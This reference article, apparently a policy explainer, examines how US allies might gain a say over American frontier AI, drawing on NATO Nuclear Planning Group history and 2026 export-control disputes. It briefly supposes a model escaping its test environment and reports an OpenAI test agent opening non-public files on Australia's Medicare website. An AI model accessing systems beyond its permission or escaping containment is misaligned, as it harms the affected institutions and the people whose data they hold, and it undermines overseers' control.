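# Proposals for an allied consultative body on American frontier AI, and the precedent of NATO nuclear planning

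## American control of frontier AI and the kinds of say an ally can have

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build most of them, under American law, and US allies have no settled right to be told what those companies plan to do, to comment on it or to object. Between 2023 and 2026, several researchers and heads of AI companies proposed remedies ranging from a NATO-style consultative group to an AI project that allied governments would own jointly. The natural precedent is NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which the alliance set up in 1966 for allied defence ministers to discuss nuclear policy.

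The American government defines frontier AI in much the same way. Guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, quoted in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers any general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, count only economically useful cognitive work, and think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field. However, President Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, as Engadget's *DOJ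 just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported.

Existing AI systems already worry governments. By the autumn of 2026, AI models had solved century-old mathematics problems (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*), and researchers testing unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. American security agencies judged that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

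### Who builds frontier AI

In December 2026 White House officials met the companies that had signed the administration's voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia is mostly a chip designer, and the other five are the main American developers of large models.

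Money explains a good part of their lead. Few states could pay for the compute, meaning chips and data centres, needed to train and run a frontier model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Five American firms will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union's programme for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money, and the EU hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors.

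The gap looks narrower when measured by the number of notable models, though a notable model can fall short of the frontier. South Korea's science ministry, using a list by the research group Epoch AI, credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. Brookings ranks the Korean models below the best American and Chinese systems. Negele and colleagues put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and found that Europe has only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

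These countries are middle powers, meaning states with economic or military weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as the UK, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Canada. Building its own models does not free a middle power from American jurisdiction. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, whose supply Washington can restrict.

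### What Washington can do

The American government does not own the frontier models, and its strongest legal hold on them comes from export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter, which lists the transactions that need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to particular buyers in China. By contrast, the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026 covered every foreign person, including citizens of allied states.

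It is doubtful whether the law extends that far. A user of a hosted model sends a prompt to the company's servers and gets an answer back, while the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, stay on those servers. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. A bill then pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

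The government could reply that access alone might give away some of what the weights contain, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because Commerce's rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

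Allies can take little comfort from the legal doubts, because Anthropic complied on the day of the letter, eleven days before the first lawsuit. Commerce has since lifted those controls but can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 takes a gentler approach, at least on paper, by directing officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) sets out the terms. A developer may consult the government on whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of its cyber capabilities. The developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly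 creates no mandatory licence.

It is hard to tell how voluntary this is in practice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. These accounts could both be true if companies treat White House requests almost as orders. They have some reason to, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the problem to the lack of a trusted,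 standard process for judging a model's risks, which leaves officials with emergency export controls and closed-door pressure.

American export controls also apply to hardware abroad. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other states. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the same rule introduced new licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five belongs to NATO, though the Commerce Department may add to the list. The department had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the change as an apparent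 expansion of the department's authority.

### Why allies care

Cyber defence is the most immediate concern. Before NATO's Ankara summit in July 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described an alliance in which Washington decides which members may use the most cyber-capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos. These models can find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. A government without one has to rely on allies to find the flaws in its hospitals' and power companies' systems before an enemy does. Axios reported that in early July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

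Economic dependence works more slowly. Brookings argues that a country which runs its industry, health service and defence on foreign models may lose practical control over them while keeping its formal sovereignty, since a foreign government can restrict access or pressure the supplier. Brookings thinks no middle power could achieve self-sufficiency, so it recommends that these states have enough capacity and choice of their own that a cut-off would not leave them helpless.

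Allies face the cyber problem even if they doubt forecasts about AGI, but the military worry depends more on those forecasts. Negele and colleagues argue that AGI could change the distribution of economic and military power, and that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign systems and relative marginalisation. They also note that experts disagree about how soon AGI will come and how much it would change, and that some consider current investment a bubble.

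An accident at an American laboratory may also harm an ally that had no part in it, because a model that escapes its test environment can do damage wherever there is a network connection. The companies in the White House accord have promised internal controls so that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Trump's new AI task force has told laboratories to report incidents to Washington, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

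### Access and a say

Much of the quarrel between Washington and its allies in 2026 concerned model access, which is permission to use a model. The supplier or its government can withdraw that permission. Access is different from a say, which is influence over how a company trains and tests a model, when and to whom it releases the model, and what users may do with it.

An ally can have access to frontier AI or a say over it without having both. A European power company that joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations, would have access but no say. A government might sit on a committee that sets safety tests without ever running the model itself. Even a copy of the weights would only let an ally run that model without the developer, and would give it no influence over the next one. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab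 Emirates, was asking for a say when he told Axios that partners should be "included in the process" of controlling these technologies, rather than simply having rules imposed on them.

An ally's say can also vary in strength, and diplomats can use "consultation" for anything from a courtesy call to something near a veto. The table separates five kinds of say. The categories are this reference's own and don't come from a treaty. The examples are all set in a block of flats to make them easy to compare.

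| Kind of say | What the ally gets | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Someone tells the ally of a decision or a danger. | The landlord pins up a notice that the water will be off on Tuesday. |
| Consultation | The decider asks for the ally's view before deciding, and may ignore it. | The landlord asks the tenants about a new lift, then orders the one he prefers. |
| Joint planning | The ally helps write the guidelines that later decisions should follow. | Tenants and landlord agree rules for urgent repairs, which he is to apply when a pipe bursts. |
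| Consent | The decider cannot lawfully act unless the ally agrees. | The landlord cannot change a fixed rent during the lease unless the tenant signs. |
| Co-ownership | The ally holds shares and votes in the project itself. | The residents buy the building together and vote on what to do with it. |

The order is roughly from weak to strong, but co-ownership does not always give an ally more power than a right of consent. An ally whose consent is required can block a decision alone, while a co-owner with a tenth of the votes can lose every ballot. Joint planning is weak in an emergency, when the United States acts and its allies learn only afterwards whether it followed the agreed rules. Consultation depends on timing, because an ally told of a release an hour beforehand has little chance to form a view, let alone change anyone's mind.

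An ally could also have different kinds of say over different decisions. For instance, it might hold a right of consent over military use of a model from its own territory but only be informed about training.

### Whom the ally would be consulting

An ally that wants a say over American nuclear weapons knows to ask the American government, which owns them. It is less clear whom to ask about frontier AI, because there is at present no single American government project to build AGI. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump put under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in October 2026, is a task force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an external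 auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January 2027, but they have not handed the government their training decisions.

Power over a frontier model is therefore split between the American government and the company that develops it. The Commerce Department can cut off foreign users, and the White House can press a company about its early customers. The company still largely decides whether to begin a training run and how bad a test result must be before work stops. A right to consult Washington would let an ally be heard on access but would mostly not cover training and testing. An agreement with the company would cover both, but the Commerce Department could override the company's promises of access by letter, as it did in June. So the proposals differ on whether allies should deal with the American government, the companies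 or both. Some assume that Washington will eventually take charge of AGI development, which would make the comparison with nuclear weapons much closer.

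## What NATO's Nuclear Planning Group promised allies and what it delivered

In the 1950s NATO's European members relied for their defence on American nuclear weapons, which an American president could use, or refuse to use, without asking them. The allies argued about this for more than ten years before they set up the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), which left the decision to fire with the president.

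### The problem with relying on American weapons

At first NATO governments hardly discussed who would decide to use nuclear weapons. Their conventional forces were weak, so they assumed that Washington would answer a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons more or less automatically. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, said that his country would rely on its capacity to retaliate instantly, at places "of our own choosing". Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, was unsure whether "our" included Canada, and suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". The strategist Klaus Knorr later coined the variant *No Annihilation Without Representation*, which became the title of a history, based on declassified papers, of how NATO would have decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

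Allies also knew little about the weapons. *A nuclear education* (Sayle, 2020) found that American officials in the 1950s released only limited information even about the weapons in NATO's own war plans. Field Marshal Montgomery, the British deputy to NATO's supreme commander, thought there was too much "United States Eyes Only" at headquarters.

The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed Europeans that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities. This made the American guarantee hard to believe, because a Soviet invasion would threaten the existence of the ally but not of the United States, which could avoid nuclear retaliation by staying out (Van Hooft, 2026, *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*). West Germany, Italy and Norway were among the countries that considered or began their own nuclear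 programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s.

A veto would not have solved the problem. It might have stopped a rash president from starting a nuclear war in Europe, but it would also have let Moscow hope that one of fifteen governments would be too afraid to approve a nuclear strike. The West Germans feared that a slow decision would leave the interior of their country in ruins, so they saw some merit in leaving the decision to Washington, provided that Washington consulted them first. Some members of the Danish government wanted no part in the decision, because voters who knew that Denmark had influence would press it to say no.

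Several people proposed voting schemes. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle suggested a directorate of the United States, Britain and France. In early 1962 Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, proposed weighted votes and a small group of states that would decide for the rest. Knorr's plan of 1963 would have let five members decide by majority in wartime, so three countries without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the two that had them. The Americans rejected both of Stikker's ideas, and it is hard to imagine any president accepting Knorr's.

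### The Multilateral Force

American officials also offered allies a share in the weapons themselves. The Multilateral Force was to be a missile fleet that several allies would own and crew together. The idea dated from the end of the Eisenhower administration, and Kennedy's officials developed it. The 1963 plan was for 25 surface ships carrying a total of 200 Polaris missiles, with sailors from at least three countries on each ship. The US Navy tested a mixed crew on one of its destroyers.

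This fleet was the nearest NATO came to joint ownership of nuclear weapons, and it failed because the allies could not agree on who would control the firing of its missiles. If the United States kept its veto, the Europeans would be paying for ships that could fire only with American consent, when the United States already had plenty of missiles. Giving up the veto would have given West Germany part control of a nuclear force less than twenty years after the war, a prospect that alarmed the Soviet Union and several allies. Britain proposed a rival scheme, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, and France opposed the whole idea. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964.

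### The founding of the group

In May 1965, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, suggested to his NATO colleagues that a special committee of ministers study how allies could take a larger part in nuclear planning, leaving aside who owned the weapons. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, a collection of documents for the group's fiftieth anniversary, records that ten defence ministers met in Paris on 27 November 1965. They came from Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United States and West Germany. They set up working groups on communications, data exchange and nuclear planning.

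McNamara chaired the working group on planning, with the British, West German, Italian and Turkish ministers as members. They met four times in 1966 and discussed strategic weapons, tactical weapons and the rules for a permanent body. On 14 December 1966 NATO ministers accepted the committee's advice and agreed to create a Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee, open to all members, to deal with policy, and a Nuclear Planning Group of seven to do the detailed work under it.

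Historians differ over what McNamara was offering the allies. A common account is that Washington could not agree with its allies on sharing weapons, so it shared the planning instead. Andrew Priest sums this up in an essay title as a move "from hardware to software". Helga Haftendorn's *NATO and the Nuclear Revolution* (1996) treats these years as a wider crisis of the alliance's credibility. Sayle starts the story earlier and puts more weight on the allies' ignorance. He argues that American officials gradually decided that much of the tension in NATO came from how little allies knew about the American arsenal and its intended uses, and that McNamara concluded that educating them about nuclear weapons would serve American interests best.

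These accounts could all be true, but Sayle's suggests that the group gave allies less. The United States could explain nuclear planning to them without giving them control over it. Sayle also had better evidence than some earlier writers, such as Paul Buteux, who published his study of nuclear consultation in 1983, when most of the group's papers were still secret.

### How the group works

Ministers from the group's first seven members met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other eligible allies took one-year turns in the remaining three. Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey went first. NATO ended the rotation in 1979, and today every ally is a member except France, which left the integrated military command in 1966 and has chosen to stay outside the group. Most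 of the 31 members have no nuclear weapons. Iceland, which has no army, first attended in 1987, according to Alberque's *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*.

NATO's secretary general chairs the group, which usually meets at the level of defence ministers. Officials do most of the work beforehand. A Staff Group from the national delegations in Brussels prepares the meetings and follows up on the decisions. The High Level Group, which NATO set up in 1977, advises the ministers. It brings together senior policy officials from the capitals to discuss force plans, exercises and the safety of the weapons. The United States, which owns most of the weapons, chairs it.

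In these meetings, the United States and its allies discuss nuclear doctrine, which weapons NATO needs in Europe, how to exercise with them, and the communications that would carry an order to use them. Van Hooft adds that the group gives Europeans some insight into American planning and targeting. But the United States does not share the power to release its weapons, or custody of them in peacetime.

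The group decides by consensus, as all NATO committees do, so any member can block a common policy. This in effect gives each member a veto over what NATO says and plans, but not over what an American president does with American weapons. Governments that dislike a text can also enter a reservation instead of blocking it, and Alberque's list of communiqués includes several reservations by Denmark and Greece.

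### The promise of 1962

The Nuclear Planning Group rests on a promise made before it was created. In May 1962, NATO ministers met in Athens and agreed guidelines on when allies would consult before using nuclear weapons. *No Annihilation Without Representation* sets out the three situations the ministers had in mind.

| Situation | What allies could expect |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union attacks NATO with nuclear weapons. | The chances to consult would be "extremely limited". |
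| The Soviet Union launches a large conventional attack. | Ministers "anticipated" that allies would consult. |
| A more ambiguous attack threatens allied forces and territory, and conventional forces cannot hold it. | Allies would consult beforehand in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body. |

The promise also had a general qualification, "time and circumstances permitting". That spring the United States agreed to consult the council about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, again if there was time. Ministers also decided that all members should exchange information about the role of nuclear weapons in NATO's defence.

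The Athens guidelines offered allies consultation but did not require their consent. Consultation grew less likely as the danger became more urgent, and the guidelines left the United States to judge whether there was time for it.

### Who could release a weapon

Only the American president and the British prime minister could authorize the use of their own countries' nuclear weapons. By the early 1980s NATO had a rough procedure for consulting the other allies. A commander who could no longer hold the front would warn the allied governments and then request permission to use particular weapons. The governments would send their views through NATO to Washington and London, and the two leaders would decide and inform the other allies.

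This had taken a long time to work out. During a 1966 exercise, someone asked General Lyman Lemnitzer, the supreme commander in Europe, what he did with requests for nuclear release. He replied that he put them on the secretary general's desk.

In 1968 Manlio Brosio, NATO's secretary general, tried to clarify the procedure by sending member governments a questionnaire. He asked who would take the final decision, who could start a consultation and whether allies should try to reach a common judgement. The United States chose not to answer. The other allies agreed that governments should be able to express their views and that the nuclear power would still decide. Canadian and British representatives went further and suggested that NATO's council or its defence committee could veto the use of weapons that a president had released. American officials objected that an enemy could then paralyse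 the alliance by disabling a single channel of consultation.

That was a reasonable worry, but American officials also wanted to remain free to decide without the allies. In May 1969 the defense secretary told President Nixon in a memorandum that Washington did not have to consult NATO even about a commander's formal request until it had tentatively decided to grant it. Five years later Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that the purpose of consultation was not "the development of a collective view". A 1985 US Senate report concluded that consultation was not mandatory and that the chain of command could release a weapon without it.

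The allies won one refinement in 1968, when NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the countries most directly concerned. These were the countries that supplied the warheads, supplied or crewed the means of delivery, or had territory on or from which the weapons would be used. NATO had no formula for turning that weight into votes.

NATO exercises showed how little time this procedure might leave, and they gave little practice to the people who would have had to agree in a real war. American officials who reviewed a 1975 exercise worried about how long commanders' requests took to reach Brussels and the capitals. The West German ambassador complained that his country had sent senior people while others had not. No political authorities took part in the 1983 exercise Able Archer, which rehearsed the move to nuclear weapons.

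NATO now makes the larger claim that allies keep political control of all aspects of its nuclear deterrent "at all times and under all circumstances". The group's stated remit has also grown. NATO describes it as a forum for peacetime, crisis and conflict, whereas during the Cold War it dealt only with peacetime planning, and other NATO bodies would have handled the wartime requests. But it is hard to see how a vote in Brussels could stop a president from firing an American missile from an American submarine.

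### Nuclear sharing and the host's power to refuse

Some allies have a part in the weapons as well as in the planning. In December 1957 NATO agreed that the United States would keep nuclear warheads in Europe and could hand them to allied forces in wartime. Outside experts usually list Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as the hosts today. The arrangement works roughly like this:

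1. American personnel guard B61 gravity bombs in vaults on an allied air base. The United States has custody, and nobody can arm a bomb without American codes.
2. The host country provides aircraft that can carry the bombs, increasingly the F-35, and trains its crews for the mission without live weapons.
3. In a crisis the allies consult. NATO's public account of nuclear sharing from 2022 also requires explicit approval by the NPG before such a mission.
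4. If the president authorises release, the American guards unlock the bombs and hand them over.
5. The host government decides whether its own crews take off.

Both the United States and the host government must agree before the host's pilots can use the bombs. The host can physically enforce its right of consent by keeping its pilots on the ground. However, it can only refuse to take part. The president can still use American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and the host cannot use the bombs without the president's approval.

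Several allies obtained further promises by dealing with Washington directly. Britain, which had claimed a say since the wartime Quebec Agreement, had an understanding that the president and prime minister would decide jointly before certain forces used American nuclear weapons from British bases. Italy obtained a dual key for the Jupiter missiles the United States was placing there, then asked for the same right over every nuclear weapon on its soil. The Americans agreed after some resistance. West Germany obtained a promise of consultation under Johnson and wanted Nixon to confirm it. Norway asked that no allied nuclear weapon strike a target on its territory without its approval, and in 1960 NATO's commander answered that he would seek approval "to the maximum practicable extent".

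Such promises could be worded very carefully. A 1971 agreement required the British prime minister to consult the West German chancellor before releasing British weapons stored in Germany, but not to get his consent.

### The guidelines of 1969

The group's first big task arose from NATO's adoption in 1967 of "flexible response", a strategy of meeting an attack with conventional forces if possible and escalating to nuclear weapons if not. Before an all-out nuclear strike, NATO might use a few nuclear weapons, perhaps as a demonstration or against selected military targets. The allies had not agreed what this first use was supposed to achieve.

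In November 1969 the group approved the *Provisional Political Guidelines for the Initial Defensive Tactical Use of Nuclear Weapons by NATO*. British and West German officials, under the defence ministers Denis Healey and Gerhard Schröder, had done much of the drafting. The guidelines treated first use mainly as a signal. A limited strike was meant to show Soviet leaders that the alliance would go further and to give them a chance to stop. The Europeans, especially the Germans, preferred this to a long nuclear battle on their own land.

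Here joint planning changed the result, because European ministers helped define the purpose of first use for the whole alliance. Later discussions built on their work. In 1974, for example, NATO began to study what it should tell the enemy before or just after a first strike, and soon met the problem that a warning might provoke the Soviet Union to strike first.

It is much less certain that the guidelines would have influenced decisions in a war. They were provisional and covered only the initial use of nuclear weapons. Until 1986, NATO had no agreed general guidelines that also covered later strikes. An American president could have followed the provisional guidelines, ignored them or found that they no longer fit the situation.

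### The alert of October 1973

In October 1973 Israel was fighting Egypt and Syria, and the superpowers were supplying opposite sides. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon proposing that American and Soviet troops enforce a ceasefire together, and warned that the Soviet Union might act alone. Henry Kissinger and other senior officials met at the White House that night, without Nixon. Shortly before midnight they raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces and troops in allied countries, to DEFCON 3.

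Kissinger told the British ambassador in the small hours, after the order had gone out, and the other allies heard later. European governments complained that Washington had raised the risk of war from bases on their soil without asking them. American officials replied that there had been no time. The allies learned of the decision too late to influence it.

The alert did not clearly break the Athens promise, which covered the use of nuclear weapons but not preparations to use them. Britain's stronger agreement had a similar gap. It required a joint decision before certain forces used nuclear weapons, but British cabinet papers of 1983 describe long-standing arrangements that let American aircraft disperse or take off without the president and prime minister consulting first. An ally can therefore have a promise about the use of nuclear weapons without having any say over the steps that lead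 to it.

A few months earlier, in June 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, in which they agreed to consult each other urgently if a nuclear conflict threatened. Washington had shown the text to the British but not to all its allies. Georg Leber, West Germany's defence minister, reported that many German officials thought the agreement might require the superpowers to consult each other before any use of nuclear weapons, which would undermine NATO's strategy. American officials assured the allies that the Athens guidelines still applied.

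### The neutron weapon, 1977–78

The neutron weapon was a small nuclear warhead that released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast than an ordinary one. It was meant to kill Soviet tank crews while doing less damage to the German towns around them. In June 1977 the *Washington Post* reported that the American budget included money for it, and protests spread in Europe. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called the weapon a perversion of human thinking.

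President Carter did not want to build an unpopular weapon for Europe unless Europeans agreed to have it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt thought production was for the Americans to decide, and he would not accept the weapon if West Germany was the only country in mainland Europe to host it. The allies discussed it in the NPG in autumn 1977 and in other talks over the following months. By March 1978 officials had worked out a compromise. The United States would announce production and offer not to deploy the weapon in exchange for Soviet restraint. If that failed, the allies would support deployment about two years later.

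Carter then had the planned NATO meeting cancelled, and on 7 April he announced that he was postponing production. Schmidt was furious. He had spent months persuading his party to accept a weapon that many of its members hated.

The allies had a good deal of consultation in this case, and some joint planning towards the end. Their doubts surely affected the outcome, since Carter would have found it easier to go ahead if European governments had publicly asked for the weapon. However, the compromise they had helped draft did not bind him. People still argue about whether his allies' reluctance or his own dislike of the weapon influenced him more, and the two are difficult to separate.

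### The missile decision of December 1979

The Soviet Union was meanwhile deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit all of western Europe. In October 1977 Schmidt warned in a London lecture that Soviet-American arms talks could leave Europe exposed if they dealt only with the superpowers' longest-range weapons. The NPG formed the High Level Group that month to study NATO's nuclear forces in Europe. Within a few months the group's officials agreed that NATO needed more weapons that could reach Soviet territory from Europe, then discussed which types and how many.

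On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed to deploy 572 new American missiles. West Germany would take all 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the 464 cruise missiles would go to Britain, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. At the same time the ministers offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons, and the United States promised to withdraw 1,000 older warheads from Europe.

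Allied governments shaped this decision far more than they had the others. Schmidt again insisted that West Germany not be the only host on the mainland, which made Italian agreement essential. Governments that faced strong opposition at home needed the offer of talks to win over their parliaments. Each host could also refuse its share. The Dutch put off their decision on deployment for years, and the Belgians also delayed theirs. The allies changed the plan's size, location and diplomacy through joint planning in the High Level Group and their right of consent over deployments on their own soil.

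The allies still did not control the missiles, which the United States would own and operate. In 1983 British ministers considered asking for a dual key and decided against it, partly because it would suggest a loss of confidence in the Americans and partly because Italy would want one too. But the allies had some practical influence. American crews were supposed to drive the cruise missiles out of their bases before firing them, and would need the help of the national authorities to do so. The Senate report of 1985 called this an "effective potential veto". The veto was weak because the missiles could also be fired from inside the base.

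### Which kinds of say NATO delivered

NATO gave its members much more information than they had in the 1950s, and joint planning that sometimes mattered. It promised to consult them before nuclear use but never had to keep that promise in a war. Members gained the power to give or withhold consent mostly by hosting nuclear weapons. That power covered the host's own territory, aircraft and crews, and it rested on bilateral agreements and physical control as much as on NPG decisions. The Multilateral Force would have added co-ownership, but NATO abandoned it.

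The group was only one source of the allies' leverage over the 1979 result. Washington also needed places to put its missiles, and European parliaments could refuse them. The High Level Group helped because its members had the same facts and had worked through the options together, so a host government could make precise demands. In October 1973, by contrast, the Americans had only hours to decide and needed no new permission, so they acted without the allies.

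The Nuclear Planning Group shared the planning with allies and left the final decision in Washington, which arguably gave them much of what they wanted. They did not seek as much control as possible, because too much would have made the American threat less believable and the allies less safe. But this defence of the arrangement depends on the allies trusting the president to act when they need him and to hold back when they don't.

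### The group in 2026

The group is still active and has become more open about its work. On 18 June 2026 its ministers met in Brussels and agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning capacity. They announced this in their first public statement on the nuclear mission since 2007, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*. Officials in the High Level Group had prepared the meeting in May. They met again in Helsinki on 21 October to act on the ministers' instructions, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO allies chart future of nuclear deterrence in Helsinki meeting* (2026).

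A senior NATO official told UK Defence Journal that the United States was "fully leaning in" to nuclear sharing and that ministers had discussed no change to the American guarantee. The official also said that better planning and communications would let allies take decisions "at the speed of relevance". Difficulty in reaching decisions quickly also slowed the exercises of the 1970s, when half as many governments were involved.

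There is more doubt outside the group's meetings. Van Hooft thinks the United States has damaged confidence in its guarantee by threatening to annex Greenland, a Danish territory, and by going to war with Iran without notifying allies. He also points out that interest in nuclear sharing has grown among the most threatened states. Poland has repeatedly signalled that it wants to join, and South Korean leaders have asked how the NATO countries that host American nuclear weapons do it.

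Some allies are also looking beyond the United States. In March 2026 President Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France will enlarge its arsenal and hold exercises with several allies. France remains outside the NPG and has given no other country a say over its weapons. Finland has changed its law to let allies bring nuclear weapons into the country for its defence. Investor.bg's *НАТО ще модернизира ядрените си способности и ще подобрява планирането* reported that the Finnish parliament voted by 125 to 61 in June to lift the long-standing ban. But it also cited unnamed sources who said that nobody was discussing American nuclear bases in additional countries.

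## Two episodes of 2026 in which allies were not consulted

Allies have no equivalent of the Nuclear Planning Group for frontier AI, and its absence mattered twice within a week in June 2026. On 12 June the American government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models without first consulting the governments that wanted to use them for cyber defence. On 18 June an AI agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australia learned of this from an email twelve weeks later.

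### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026. Because of the model's hacking abilities, the company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their own code before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the only partner outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

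The European Commission spent weeks lobbying for a place. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, but the two sides had not yet agreed on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

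On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, but it did not name the organisations. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and ENISA were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a report that lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

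Some later accounts, including Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, say that Europe gained Mythos on 2 June and lost it ten days later. This is probably too strong for ENISA, which had only an invitation on 12 June. Anthropic required each new organisation to meet its security conditions before using the model, and Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic allarga l’accesso a Mythos anche all'Europa (e l’Italia)* noted in June that the EU still had to work out a secure way to do so. NATO's position is less clear, because Anthropic did not name the new partners.

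### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign access to both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

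Anthropic attributed the order only to "the US government", but an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was legally a licence requirement, which the department imposed through one of its private "is-informed" letters, although commentators have called it a ban, an embargo and a recall. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this when he wrote in the department's later letters that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic could therefore, in principle, have applied for permission to serve an allied agency. The order had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

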